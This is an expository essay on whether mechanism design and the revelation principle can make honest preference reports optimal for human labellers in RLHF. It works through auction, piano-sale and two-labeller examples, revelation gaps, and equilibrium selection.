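# Direct mechanisms for human preference labelling: can training make honest reports optimal when labellers' strategies are unknown?

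## Preference labelling as a reporting game, and what the revelation principle says

In preference labelling, developers ask people, called labellers, which of two outputs from an AI model is better, and train the model on their answers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs, to the answers. They then train the main model to produce outputs that score highly. Many labellers are paid, and some also use the model and so have a stake in how it behaves. Either incentive can give a labeller a reason to choose something other than the output they think is better.

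Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make decisions that depend on people's private information. By the revelation principle, a theorem in this field, if a scheme has an equilibrium in which people answer strategically, then another scheme gives the same results and has an equilibrium in which they answer honestly. The second scheme simulates people's strategies, so using it for labelling requires knowing those strategies.

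### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers ask labellers for comparisons because people find them easier than scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that an evaluator can say which of two responses is better but cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text. Each record holds a prompt, the response the labeller preferred and the one they rejected.

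Turning these records into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a labeller picks output A over output B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the probability is about 73%. Scores of 13 and 12 give the same probability because only the gap matters, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

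Fitting uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If labellers picked A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. A neural network usually computes the scores from the prompt and the response, so the reward model can also score responses that nobody has compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

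In the last stage, the main model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, where the scores are most trustworthy. According to Rawat, this procedure aims to make a response's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. For example, if the starting model produces A and B equally often, λ is 0.5, and A scores 1 higher than B, then A becomes about seven times as likely as B.

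If the same labellers instead pick A in 90 of the 100 comparisons, because they want to be sure of getting it, the fitted gap rises to ln 9, about 2.2, and A becomes 81 times as likely as B. These labellers may all sincerely lean towards A and have hidden only their hesitation, but the reward model cannot distinguish hidden hesitation from strong preference. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula and also treats the clicks as accurate reports of preference.

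Labels now come from AI feedback and task verifiers as well as from human annotators and expert raters, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. Rawat describes two substitutes for human labels. Constitutional AI replaces people's judgements of harmlessness with a short list of written principles. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a language model to label the pairs, and it has matched human labels on summarisation and dialogue tasks.

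### Labelling as a mechanism

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) traces mechanism design back to that definition. Preference labelling fits this definition. Rawat likewise writes that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed", from labellers who may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

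A labeller's private information, which economists call the type, is the reward function that describes their preferences. The message is a set of clicks on pairs of outputs. The outcome is the trained model and any payments, and the rule is the fitting and training procedure that produces the model from the clicks. A strategy assigns a message to every possible type. Two examples are "click on the output I like better" and "always click on the more cautious output, because the other labellers are reckless".

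The developer has to fix the rule for using the answers before anyone answers. Labellers can't judge whether honesty is their best strategy without knowing what would follow from each answer, and a developer who reweights the answers after seeing them has changed the game. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014, pseudonymous) lists distrust that the operator will keep to the rule among the practical obstacles to asking people directly for their types.

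In a direct mechanism, participants report only their type, so a labeller would report an entire reward function, or the numbers that define one. Every other mechanism is indirect, including clicking on pairs, where each click reveals at most one comparison. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) drew the distinction in this form in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, and they warn that participants in a direct mechanism may report false types even in equilibrium.

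### Honest whatever others do, or honest in equilibrium

A direct mechanism is strategyproof if honest reporting is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others do. Honesty is then a dominant strategy. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the item is worth 0.8 to a bidder, bidding 0.9 instead of 0.8 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 0.8 and 0.9, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding 0.7 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 0.7 and 0.8, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. The bidder therefore doesn't need to guess what rivals will bid. Dasgupta and colleagues see an advantage for the designer too, who needs to know nothing about participants' psychology beyond basic self-interest.

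The weaker standard, Bayes–Nash equilibrium, assumes a prior, which is a probability distribution from which everyone believes the participants' types are drawn. A set of strategies is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if each participant, knowing their own type, does best on average by following their strategy while the others follow theirs. In an honest equilibrium, honesty is therefore best on average if the others are honest and their types are distributed according to the prior. A strategyproof mechanism also meets this standard, since a report that is best in every case is best on average, but a mechanism with an honest equilibrium need not be strategyproof. If it isn't, a labeller has to trust that the others are honest and that the prior describes their preferences, neither of which matters to a labeller in a strategyproof scheme.

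### The principle and its proof

The revelation principle has a version for each standard. The version for dominant strategies goes back to Gibbard (1973), *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, which is better known for proving that all significant voting systems without an element of chance allow strategic voting. If a mechanism gives every type of every participant a dominant strategy, then some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes and makes honesty dominant.

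Several economists found the second version independently during the 1970s, among them Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, and Roger Myerson. *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (Myerson, 1977) circulated before its journal publication in 1979. For any Bayes–Nash equilibrium of a mechanism under a given prior, there is a direct mechanism that produces the same outcomes and has honest reporting as a Bayes–Nash equilibrium under that prior.

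The proof constructs the direct mechanism from the original one. Let g be the original mechanism's rule, and let s₁, …, sₙ be the participants' equilibrium strategies. In the direct mechanism, the designer asks each participant to report a type. Given the reports θ₁, …, θₙ, the designer computes the messages s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ) that participants of those types would have sent, and applies g to them. The new rule is h(θ) = g(s(θ)).

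Suppose that participant i has type θᵢ and considers reporting θᵢ′ instead. The only effect of the lie is that the designer feeds the message sᵢ(θᵢ′) into the old rule where sᵢ(θᵢ) would have gone. But participant i was free to send sᵢ(θᵢ′) in the original mechanism, and sᵢ(θᵢ) was already the best choice there:

uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), m₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ′), m₋ᵢ)),

where uᵢ is the participant's utility given the true type and m₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's messages. If sᵢ was a dominant strategy, the inequality holds for every m₋ᵢ, so honesty is dominant in the new mechanism. If the strategies formed a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the inequality holds on average over the others' types, provided that the others' messages are the equilibrium ones. Those are the messages that the designer will use for them if they report honestly, so honesty is the best reply to honesty.

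As badger puts it, the strategy has been packaged inside the mechanism. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents the same construction as a pact in which the bidder promises to state a true value and the auctioneer promises to place the bid that the bidder would have made in equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but the same direct mechanism may also have dishonest ones.

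### Two bidders who bid half their value

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidders bid less than the item is worth to them, because winning with a bid of their full value would bring no gain. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) shows that two bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 each bid half their value.

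If the rival bids half of their value, a bid of b, for b up to one half, wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. A bidder with value v expects a gain of (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2, so bidding half is the best response. With a value of 0.8, a bid of 0.4 yields 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on average, while bids of 0.3 and 0.5 both yield 0.30. Roughgarden and colleagues note that this equilibrium is unique.

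In the direct version, both bidders report their values, and the one with the higher report gets the item and pays half of that report. A bidder with value 0.8 who reports 0.8 again has an expected gain of 0.32, and reports of 0.6 and 1 again yield 0.30. Honesty is now an equilibrium because the auctioneer does the halving, but it is not a dominant strategy. If the rival were known to report 0.2 every time, the same bidder would gain about 0.7 by reporting 0.21 and paying about 0.1, but only 0.4 by reporting honestly.

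With n bidders whose values have this distribution, the winner in the direct version pays 1 − 1/n of their reported value, which is 90% for ten bidders. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2011) uses this version because honesty is then the bidder's equilibrium strategy however many rivals take part. The auctioneer now does the calculation instead of the bidder, and so needs to know the number of bidders and the distribution of their values.

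That information includes the prior. Roughgarden and colleagues also give the equilibrium for a case in which one bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. By their formulas, with a value of 0.8, the first bidder would bid about 0.46 and the second about 0.36. An auctioneer who still halved each report to set the bid would no longer get honest reports. If the second bidder's value is 1.6, an honest report wins and brings a gain of 0.8, but a report just above 1 also beats an honest rival and brings a gain of about 1.1.

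The rules of the first-price auction are the same in both cases. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) draws the general lesson that an indirect mechanism has no single direct counterpart, because the action the designer takes for a reported type varies with the prior and the equilibrium. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) goes further and proves that a designer who relies on the revelation principle in all environments must, in general, know the prior.

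### What the conversion leaves unchanged

The direct mechanism reproduces the old outcomes, including the bad ones. The Academy's example is the sale of a piano. Seller and buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. To get a better deal, the seller names a price above what the piano is worth to them, and the buyer names one below. If their values are uniform between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller. A seller who values it at 0.5 and a buyer who values it at 0.7 don't trade, though both would have gained. In the direct version, they would report these values honestly and still not trade, because honest reports are optimal only if the mechanism rules out such trades.

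Likewise, if strategic clicking under a labelling scheme leads to a poor compromise between labellers, the scheme's honest counterpart yields the same compromise. But the honest version also produces a true record of what people want, and labellers no longer have to work out how to click.

Economists seldom build these counterparts. They use the principle to simplify impossibility proofs, because showing that no honest direct mechanism can achieve a goal is enough to show that no mechanism can. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this approach in 1983 to prove that no mechanism with voluntary participation secures every worthwhile trade in settings like the piano sale. Such a proof requires only that equilibrium strategies exist, but a working labelling scheme needs them written down as a function that takes a person's reward function and returns the clicks that person would have made.

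An auctioneer can derive such a function from a prior over values and the assumption that bidders want to buy cheaply. It is less clear how a designer would find the strategy to simulate for labellers. Their clicks may depend on whether they care about the finished model or only about their pay, on what they believe about the other labellers, and on whether they think strategically at all. Dasgupta and colleagues had already noted in 1979 that, in the equilibrium version, the planner can construct the mechanism only if he knows the probabilities that participants assign to one another's characteristics.

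## A two-labeller scheme converted into a direct mechanism

With two labellers and two outputs, a designer can work out by hand the strategy to simulate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a case of this size to prove that an existing way of combining labellers' preferences rewards lying. Each output has two known features, which might measure how detailed and how cautious it is. Each labeller gives each feature a weight and values an output at the weighted sum of its features. Labeller 1 has weights (1, 0) and so cares only about the first feature, while labeller 2 has weights (0, 1) and cares only about the second. Output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has (3/4, 0), so labeller 1 values a at 1/2 and b at 3/4, and labeller 2 values a at 1/2 and b at 0.

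Both labellers report weights, and the rule picks the output with the highest summed reported reward. If both report honestly, output a totals 1 and output b totals 3/4, so a wins. In the published example, labeller 1 instead reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature. The total for output a falls to 1/2, b wins, and labeller 1 gets 3/4 rather than 1/2.

Labeller 2 could respond by reporting (0, 2), which makes *a* win again, and labeller 1 could then exaggerate further. If reports can be any size, this contest has no equilibrium for the revelation principle to convert into a direct mechanism. So suppose the designer limits reports to length 1 (the squares of the two weights may sum to at most 1) and tosses a coin if the totals tie. The limit, the coin toss and the calculations that follow from them are additions to the published example.

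A report of (x, y) changes a's lead over b by y/2 − x/4. Within the limit, the report that lowers the lead most is about (0.45, −0.89), which cuts it by √5/4, or about 0.56. The opposite report, (−0.45, 0.89), raises it by the same amount. Honest reports change the lead less. Labeller 1's cuts it by 0.25, and labeller 2's raises it by 0.5.

| Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Lead of a over b | Output | Value to labeller 1 | Value to labeller 2 | Total welfare |
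|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 0.25 | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| exaggerates | honest | −0.06 | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| honest | exaggerates | 0.31 | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| exaggerates | exaggerates | 0 | coin toss | 5/8 | 1/4 | 7/8 |

Labeller 1 gains by exaggerating, whatever labeller 2 does. Labeller 2 gains by exaggerating if labeller 1 does too, and loses nothing by it otherwise. With only two outputs, exaggerating your preference for one can never cause the other to be chosen, so full exaggeration is a dominant strategy for every pair of weights.

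The designer can therefore write the strategy down without knowing the prior. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, treats dominant strategies as the main exception to a general rule that outcomes depend on what participants believe about one another. With a third output, labeller 1 would usually no longer have a dominant strategy, because the report that best helps b against a is seldom the one that best helps b against c, and labeller 1 would have to guess whether a or c was more likely to beat b.

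### Exaggerating on the labellers' behalf

In the direct mechanism, the designer asks both labellers for their true weights and works out which output each prefers. The designer then submits a fully exaggerated report to the old rule on each labeller's behalf: (0.45, −0.89) if the labeller prefers b and (−0.45, 0.89) if the labeller prefers a.

If both labellers are honest, the exaggerations cancel and the coin flip determines the outcome. Labeller 1 then expects 5/8, but would get 1/2 by claiming to prefer a, because the designer would push for a on both labellers' behalf. Labeller 2 expects 1/4 and would get 0 by claiming to prefer b. Honesty is now optimal for each labeller, whatever the other reports.

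Total welfare is still 7/8, below the 1 that honest reports produced under the old rule. The designer now has both labellers' weights and can see that a is better, but has promised to toss the coin. Using the weights to pick a would restore the old rule and give labeller 1 a reason to lie again.

The mechanism can't favour a because its outcome doesn't depend on how much each labeller cares. Labeller 2 has 1/2 at stake between the outputs and labeller 1 only 1/4. If labeller 2's weights were (0, 0.2), their stake would shrink to 0.1 and b would be the better output, but the mechanism would still flip a coin. The labellers are in effect voting, because only the direction of each preference counts. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, deliberately keep only this direction for each person on each query,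 so that nobody gains by overstating the strength of a preference.

Ignoring intensity also makes the reports that the designer collects less reliable. Labeller 1 could report (1, −1), or any other weights that favour b, and get the same result. An honest report is a best reply, but so are many false ones, which leaves labellers with no incentive to state their weights accurately.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, analyse another rule that gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Each voter names a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is the average. In equilibrium, voters whose ideal is above the outcome vote 1 and those whose ideal is below it vote 0. They cite a similar French training tax, which firms may divide among several schools and programmes but typically give to just one.

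Suppose, in an example that is not from Renault and Trannoy's paper, that three voters have ideals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The first two vote 0, the third votes 1, and the outcome is 1/3, although the ideals average 0.47. A direct mechanism would ask for the ideals and return 1/3. Renault and Trannoy show that, when votes count equally, the equilibrium outcome is always the median of the voters' ideals and a set of fixed numbers, here 1/3 and 2/3. Hervé Moulin had proved in 1980 that rules of this form are strategyproof. Simulation again makes honesty optimal but does not return the average of the honest reports. In a large population whose ideals average 0.5, the equilibrium outcome can differ from that average by as much as 0.21.

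Not every scheme that records intensity has this effect. *Overstating* analyses elections in which voters can express how strongly they feel. In its analysis, strategic voters overstate their feelings in large elections with several candidates but need not when there are few voters.

### Simulating the wrong strategy

Now suppose the designer expects only labeller 1 to be strategic. The designer exaggerates labeller 1's report before applying the old rule, but leaves labeller 2's report unchanged. If both labellers are honest, b wins by 0.06 and labeller 2 gets nothing. By reporting (−0.45, 0.89) instead of (0, 1), labeller 2 forces the coin toss and gains 1/4. The mechanism was meant to make such lies unnecessary, but it rewards this one, and the designer wrongly records that labeller 2 dislikes a feature to which he or she is indifferent.

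How much a wrong simulation matters depends on what it costs the labeller. As before, g is the old rule, sᵢ is labeller i's simulated strategy and uᵢ is labeller i's utility. Suppose that each simulated strategy is within ε of a best reply to the other simulated strategies. That is, for every type θᵢ and every message m that labeller i could have sent under the old rule,

E[uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)))] ≥ E[uᵢ(g(m, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)))] − ε,

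where E averages over the others' types. Then, if the others are honest, nobody can gain more than ε by lying in the direct mechanism. The proof follows that of the revelation principle, which is the case where ε is zero: a false report θᵢ′ only makes the designer send sᵢ(θᵢ′), which is one of the messages m, so it yields at most ε more than an honest report.

In *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021) state the same result for a seller and a single buyer who settles for any choice within ε of the best. They also assume that a buyer with several such choices takes the one that suits the seller. A designer of a labelling scheme would similarly have to assume that labellers tell the truth when lying would gain them no more than ε.

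In the faulty mechanism, ε is 1/4 for labeller 2, half of what he or she has at stake. Yet the simulated report was close to the best reply: it raised a's lead by 0.50, and the best reply would have raised it by 0.56. Labeller 2 would lose as much from any shortfall, however small, because the rule always selects whichever output is ahead.

Labeller 2 can gain less by lying if the trained model produces a and b with probabilities that depend on their scores, as it does under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the two outputs are equally likely at the start and the penalty weight is 0.5, the same mistake makes the probability of a 47% instead of 50%, and labeller 2 can gain only about 0.015 by lying.

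The condition compares the simulated strategies with one another, not with what labellers actually did. Labeller 2 may have naively reported honestly under the old rule. Passing their report through unchanged would match that behaviour perfectly but still offer a reward of 1/4 for lying. Exaggerating both labellers' reports would not match it, but would make honesty optimal. The difference may matter in practice, because participants in what Renault and Trannoy describe as the first experiment on the averaging rule misrepresented their preferences less than the equilibrium predicts. A designer who copied their behaviour would have left them room to gain by exaggerating more.

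The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the designer submits exaggerated reports for both labellers, each at half the permitted length. Neither report is a best reply under the old rule, because a longer report would win outright. But labellers can't submit longer reports in the direct mechanism. They can only choose which output the designer pushes for, so honesty remains optimal.

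### Why clicks are not a report of a type

In the example, a labeller's type is two numbers, because Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that every reward function is a weighted sum of known features. Without such an assumption, a reward function for a language model has to score every response that the model could give to every prompt, which is too many scores for anyone to write down.

Labellers may not know their own type either. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, model people who must work out their preferences by gathering and processing information, and decide what to think about as well as what to report. The revelation principle itself can also fail. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows that honest reporting can fail to be an equilibrium when sending one's whole type takes too much effort, and *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) notes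 that the principle need not hold when the designer may collect only limited information.

Clicks carry much less information than a reward function. When two bidders each bid half their value, the auctioneer can recover the values by doubling the bids, but a click on b can't be converted back into weights, because everyone who prefers b may send it. The strength of a preference shows only in how consistently a labeller chooses the same option. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest labeller 1 would pick b over a 56% of the time, and an honest labeller 2 would pick a 62% of the time. Each would have to judge this pair more than 500 times before the difference between those rates reached two standard errors.

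Using many different pairs helps, but it also gives labellers more ways to lie. Twenty pairs allow just over a million patterns of clicks, but a labeller with two weights who always clicks on the preferred output can produce at most 40 of them. This is because each pair divides the plane of possible weights along a line through the origin, 20 lines make at most 40 sectors, and all the weights within a sector produce the same clicks. Most of the million patterns therefore fit no weights.

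Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude most of this freedom. Their labellers lie by choosing false weights and then clicking as an honest person with those weights would, which brings the scheme close to a direct one. Still, under the paper's proposed method, honesty is exactly optimal if labellers report their weights directly, but in general only approximately optimal if the developer estimates the weights from clicks, because an estimation error can turn a positive weight into a negative one.

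Pooling labellers' clicks anonymously loses even more information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall balance of preference on each pair. An even split might come from people who all waver, from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference and click at random because they must choose. Asking the same person twice identifies the opposed groups, because their members repeat their answers, and letting people decline to choose identifies those with no preference.

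*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds a related limit: no estimator in a class that includes most practical learning methods can reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person. Pairs of answers known to come from the same person are enough to overcome this limit. A designer who wants to simulate strategies needs at least to know which answers come from the same person, because the construction replaces each person's message separately.

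## When the designer does not know the labellers' beliefs or which equilibrium they play

The designer could ignore what labellers believe about one another in the two-output scheme, but not when there are three outputs. Suppose a developer trains a model towards whichever of three answers gets the most clicks: a detailed one, a plain one or an evasive one. A labeller who likes the detailed answer best and the evasive one least will click on the plain one if hardly anyone else seems likely to choose the detailed one. A designer who assumes labellers believe this will click on the plain answer for everyone who reports these preferences. If the detailed answer is actually popular, such a labeller does better by claiming to find the other two equally bad, because the designer will then click on the detailed one.

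Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, considers an "ignorant principal" who must choose one mechanism for agents who know the prior. The principal wants the mechanism to perform well in every equilibrium under every prior, but can't simulate the agents' strategies because they change with the prior. Hartline's example is eBay, which applies the same rules to every item and lets each seller set a price or hold an auction. A developer who uses one comparison screen and one training procedure for tax questions, poems and medical advice is in a similar position.

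### What a designer loses by insisting on honesty

Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, introduced a measure of this loss, the revelation gap. To compute it, take a mechanism and divide its performance under a given prior by that of the best mechanism designed for that prior. The lowest such ratio, across all the priors the designer considers possible, is the mechanism's guarantee. Write ρ_all for the highest guarantee of any mechanism, and ρ_honest for the highest guarantee of any direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium under every prior. In Hartline's version,

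revelation gap = 1 − ρ_honest / ρ_all.

If some indirect mechanism guarantees 80% of the best performance and no honest direct mechanism guarantees more than 60%, the gap is 25%.

In the piano sale, the gap is as large as it can be. In one indirect mechanism, a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller names a price, which the other accepts or refuses. With values uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer who values the piano at 0.8 offers 0.4, and a seller who values it at 0.2 asks for 0.6. The traders use this prior to choose their prices, but the designer doesn't use it to set the rules. The average gain from trade is 0.125, or 89% of the 0.141 that the best mechanism designed for this prior achieves.

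This mechanism secures at least half of the best achievable gains under any prior in which the two values are independent. Hartline gives a short proof that others credit to Ilya Segal. A trader who knows the distribution of the other's value and can choose any mechanism can't do better than name one price and stick to it. The trader who names the price therefore gains at least as much as they would under the mechanism with the largest total gains. Each trader names the price half the time and never loses when the other names it, so each gets at least half of what that best mechanism would give them. The pair's combined gains are therefore at least half of the best achievable total.

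If neither trader may lose by taking part and no outsider puts in money, no honest direct mechanism guarantees any share of the gains from trade. Honesty has to be an equilibrium under every prior, including priors under which each trader is certain of the other's value. Honesty must therefore be optimal for each trader whatever the other's value is, and the bans on losses and outside money must hold in every case, not just on average.

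Suppose that the mechanism trades with probability at least ρ whenever trade is worthwhile, and with probability exactly ρ when the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.7. The buyer could report a value just above 0.5. The piano would still change hands with probability at least ρ, at no more than the reported value, so the buyer would gain almost 0.2ρ. For honesty to be optimal, the buyer must therefore gain at least 0.2ρ from an honest report. The seller could likewise report just under 0.7, so the seller must also gain at least 0.2ρ from honesty. Together they must gain at least 0.4ρ, but a trade worth 0.2 that happens with probability ρ yields only 0.2ρ. Both conditions can hold only if ρ = 0, so the revelation gap is 1.

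Labelling doesn't meet the conditions behind this result. The contradiction disappears if an outsider adds money. If the outsider put in 0.2, the buyer could pay 0.5 and the seller could receive 0.7, and honesty would be optimal for both. Developers already put in money when they pay labellers. Labellers also can't veto the trained model as a trader can refuse a sale. We therefore can't use the total gap between the direct and indirect mechanisms to predict the gap in labelling. But the indirect mechanism's advantage comes from participants knowing things the designer doesn't, and that could be true in labelling too.

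In other settings, the gap is smaller. Hartline describes selling one item to buyers who share a known spending limit, where the aim is to give it to someone who values it highly. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. For a broad family of priors, its equilibrium is the best achievable, even though the seller doesn't know the prior. The best honest direct mechanism guarantees between 37% and 99% of that, so requiring honesty might lose as little as 1% or as much as 63%. The 1% figure comes from Feng and Hartline's case of two buyers with a limit of 1 and values uniform between 0 and 5.5.

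A developer usually has some information about the prior, such as answers from earlier labellers. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021) studies a seller who knows what one earlier buyer was willing to pay. For a standard family of priors, honest direct mechanisms can guarantee about 65% of the revenue possible with full knowledge. Hartline describes an indirect mechanism that guarantees at least 77%. The price is 0.824 times the earlier buyer's value, and the new buyer must accept or refuse it before learning that value. Buyers know the average value, which the seller doesn't, and accept if the item is worth more to them than 0.824 times that average. The gap between direct and indirect mechanisms is between 16% and 31%.

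Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their indirect mechanisms work better only because the agents know something about the prior, whereas honest mechanisms of this kind don't require anyone to know it. A trader in second-hand pianos may know roughly what buyers pay, but a labeller who works alone and never sees anyone else's choices may have little idea of what the others prefer. An indirect mechanism then has less knowledge to use. Simulation also becomes harder, because the designer would have to reproduce each labeller's guess about the others, and those guesses may not follow from any shared prior.

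### Asking labellers what the others want

The piano sale and the auctions are particular cases. Whitmeyer's general result is that a designer usually has to know the prior to rely on the revelation principle everywhere. This is because a designer who considers several priors possible can rely on it everywhere only if each type of each participant has the same beliefs about the others under all of those priors, a condition called common interim beliefs. If two participants can each be of more than one type, the condition holds only when there is just one possible prior.

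To prove this, suppose two priors give each labeller the same beliefs about the other. For each combination of types, consider the ratio of its probabilities under the two priors. Because labeller 1's beliefs are the same under both priors, this ratio can depend only on labeller 1's type. Because labeller 2's beliefs are also the same, it can depend only on labeller 2's type. The ratio must therefore be the same for every combination. Since the probabilities in each prior sum to 1, the ratio is 1 and the priors are identical.

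In every realistic labelling project, the developer doesn't know the preferences of at least two labellers or the exact distribution of those preferences. By Whitmeyer's theorem, the developer then can't count on finding an honest direct mechanism as good as the best indirect one. Such a mechanism may still exist for a particular project, because the proof only constructs some environments in which the revelation principle fails.

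Uncertainty about the prior can do harm even when it leaves everyone's incentives unchanged. One of Whitmeyer's examples, adapted to labelling, shows how. Suppose that users need either short or long answers but always ask for short ones. In one market 80% need short answers, and in another 80% need long ones. An experienced annotator wants users to get what they need and knows which market the model will serve, but the developer doesn't. If the annotator decides, 80% of users get what they need in either market. A direct mechanism collects only preferences, which don't help here because users always ask for short answers and the annotator's wish to help them is the same in both markets. Without the annotator's knowledge of the market, the developer can't guarantee that more than 50% of users get what they need.

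The designer could also ask labellers for their beliefs. Whitmeyer shows that if participants report the prior along with their type, a designer who expects them to play the best equilibrium can again rely on honest direct mechanisms. Hartline warns against taking this approach too seriously. A mechanism that asks agents for the prior, compares their reports and acts on the result can match the best mechanism designed for the true prior, but Hartline treats such successes as evidence against the model. Feng and colleagues call these mechanisms "complicated and arguably impractical".

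Labellers would find this request hard to answer, because each would have to state a probability distribution over other people's reward functions, and even one reward function is too large to write down. The simplest way to compare their answers is to penalise labellers whose stated priors differ, but they could avoid the penalty by stating any prior they all expect one another to state, whether or not it is true.

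### When everyone lies together

A direct mechanism can have dishonest equilibria as well as the honest one, so the designer has to consider which of them labellers will play. Whitmeyer's main theorem, a converse to the revelation principle, is that honest direct mechanisms are as good as any others in every environment if and only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium.

The central example has two participants and two equally likely types, which could stand for a preference for short or for long answers. Each participant reports one of the two types. Both get 0 if they are both honest or both lie, and both get −1 if only one of them lies. Each participant therefore does best by matching the other, so both being honest is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. In a third equilibrium, each lies half the time. If the designer gets 10 when both are honest, 6 when both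 lie and 4 when only one lies, the designer's average payoff is 10 in the honest equilibrium and 6 in each of the other two.

Whitmeyer then adds a third message and chooses the payoffs so that sending it is always better than lying. Once the participants have ruled out lies, honesty is better than the third message, so the only equilibrium is the honest one and the designer gets 10. A direct mechanism has only as many messages as there are types, and the designer needs each type to send its own message to get 10, so no message is left over to deter lying. A designer who averages the payoffs from the best and worst equilibria would value the direct mechanism at 8 and the indirect one at 10.

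These payoffs are contrived, but Whitmeyer proves that the theorem also holds when participants care only about the outcome and their own type, and when their types are independent. Labellers can face similar incentives to match one another. If users of a five-star scale treat four stars as a complaint, someone who mildly likes an answer has to give it five to be understood. Paying labellers to agree with one another can sustain shared lies in the same way. But some direct schemes avoid the problem. In the two-output mechanism that exaggerates on the labellers' behalf, each labeller loses by claiming to prefer the output they like less, whatever the other labeller reports, so every equilibrium has the same result.

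A developer can ask labellers for honest answers and hope that the request makes the honest equilibrium the natural one to play, but the revelation principle doesn't show that this will work.

### Payments that leave only the honest equilibrium

Whitmeyer proves that, if payments are unrestricted, a designer can come as close as desired to the result of any equilibrium of any mechanism by using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest. The method starts with a mechanism in which honesty is strictly the best reply to honesty, then adds bets between participants to remove the other equilibria.

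With two labellers who are equally likely to prefer short or long answers, such a bet could have labeller 2 pay labeller 1 a fixed sum if their reports match, and labeller 1 pay labeller 2 the same sum if they differ. If labeller 2 is honest, she reports "short" half the time, so labeller 1 breaks even on average with either report and the bet gives him no reason to lie. But if labeller 2 reported "long" more than half the time, labeller 1 could profit by reporting "long" too, and labeller 2 would then want to switch to "short". If the stakes are high enough to outweigh the labellers' other motives, each report is given about half the time in any equilibrium. The general proof uses many such bets and raises the stakes faster for some participants than for others.

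Two labellers who always lie would also report each answer half the time, so the bets alone don't rule out lying. They don't need to, because a labeller who cares only about the outcome and their own preferences is affected by what the other labeller reports, not by whether it is true. If the mix of reports is the same as an honest partner would send, the labeller has the same reason to be honest as they would with an honest partner.

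Labelling satisfies few of the assumptions. A labeller may well care only about the outcome and their own preferences, and developers can pay labellers. But the bets also require labellers to lose money, and they could lose a lot because the proof does not limit the stakes. The designer must know the prior to make the bets fair. If 70% of labellers preferred long answers, the even bet would reward labeller 1 for reporting "long". The proof also assumes independent types, but labellers who share a language, a profession or an employer are likely to share preferences.

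### Developers who change the rule afterwards

So far, the designer has kept to the announced rule. In the two-output scheme, honesty was optimal only while labeller 1 could trust the promise to toss a coin. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, describe the general problem that an honest report reveals the agent's type, which the agent may prefer to hide from a designer who is free to react.

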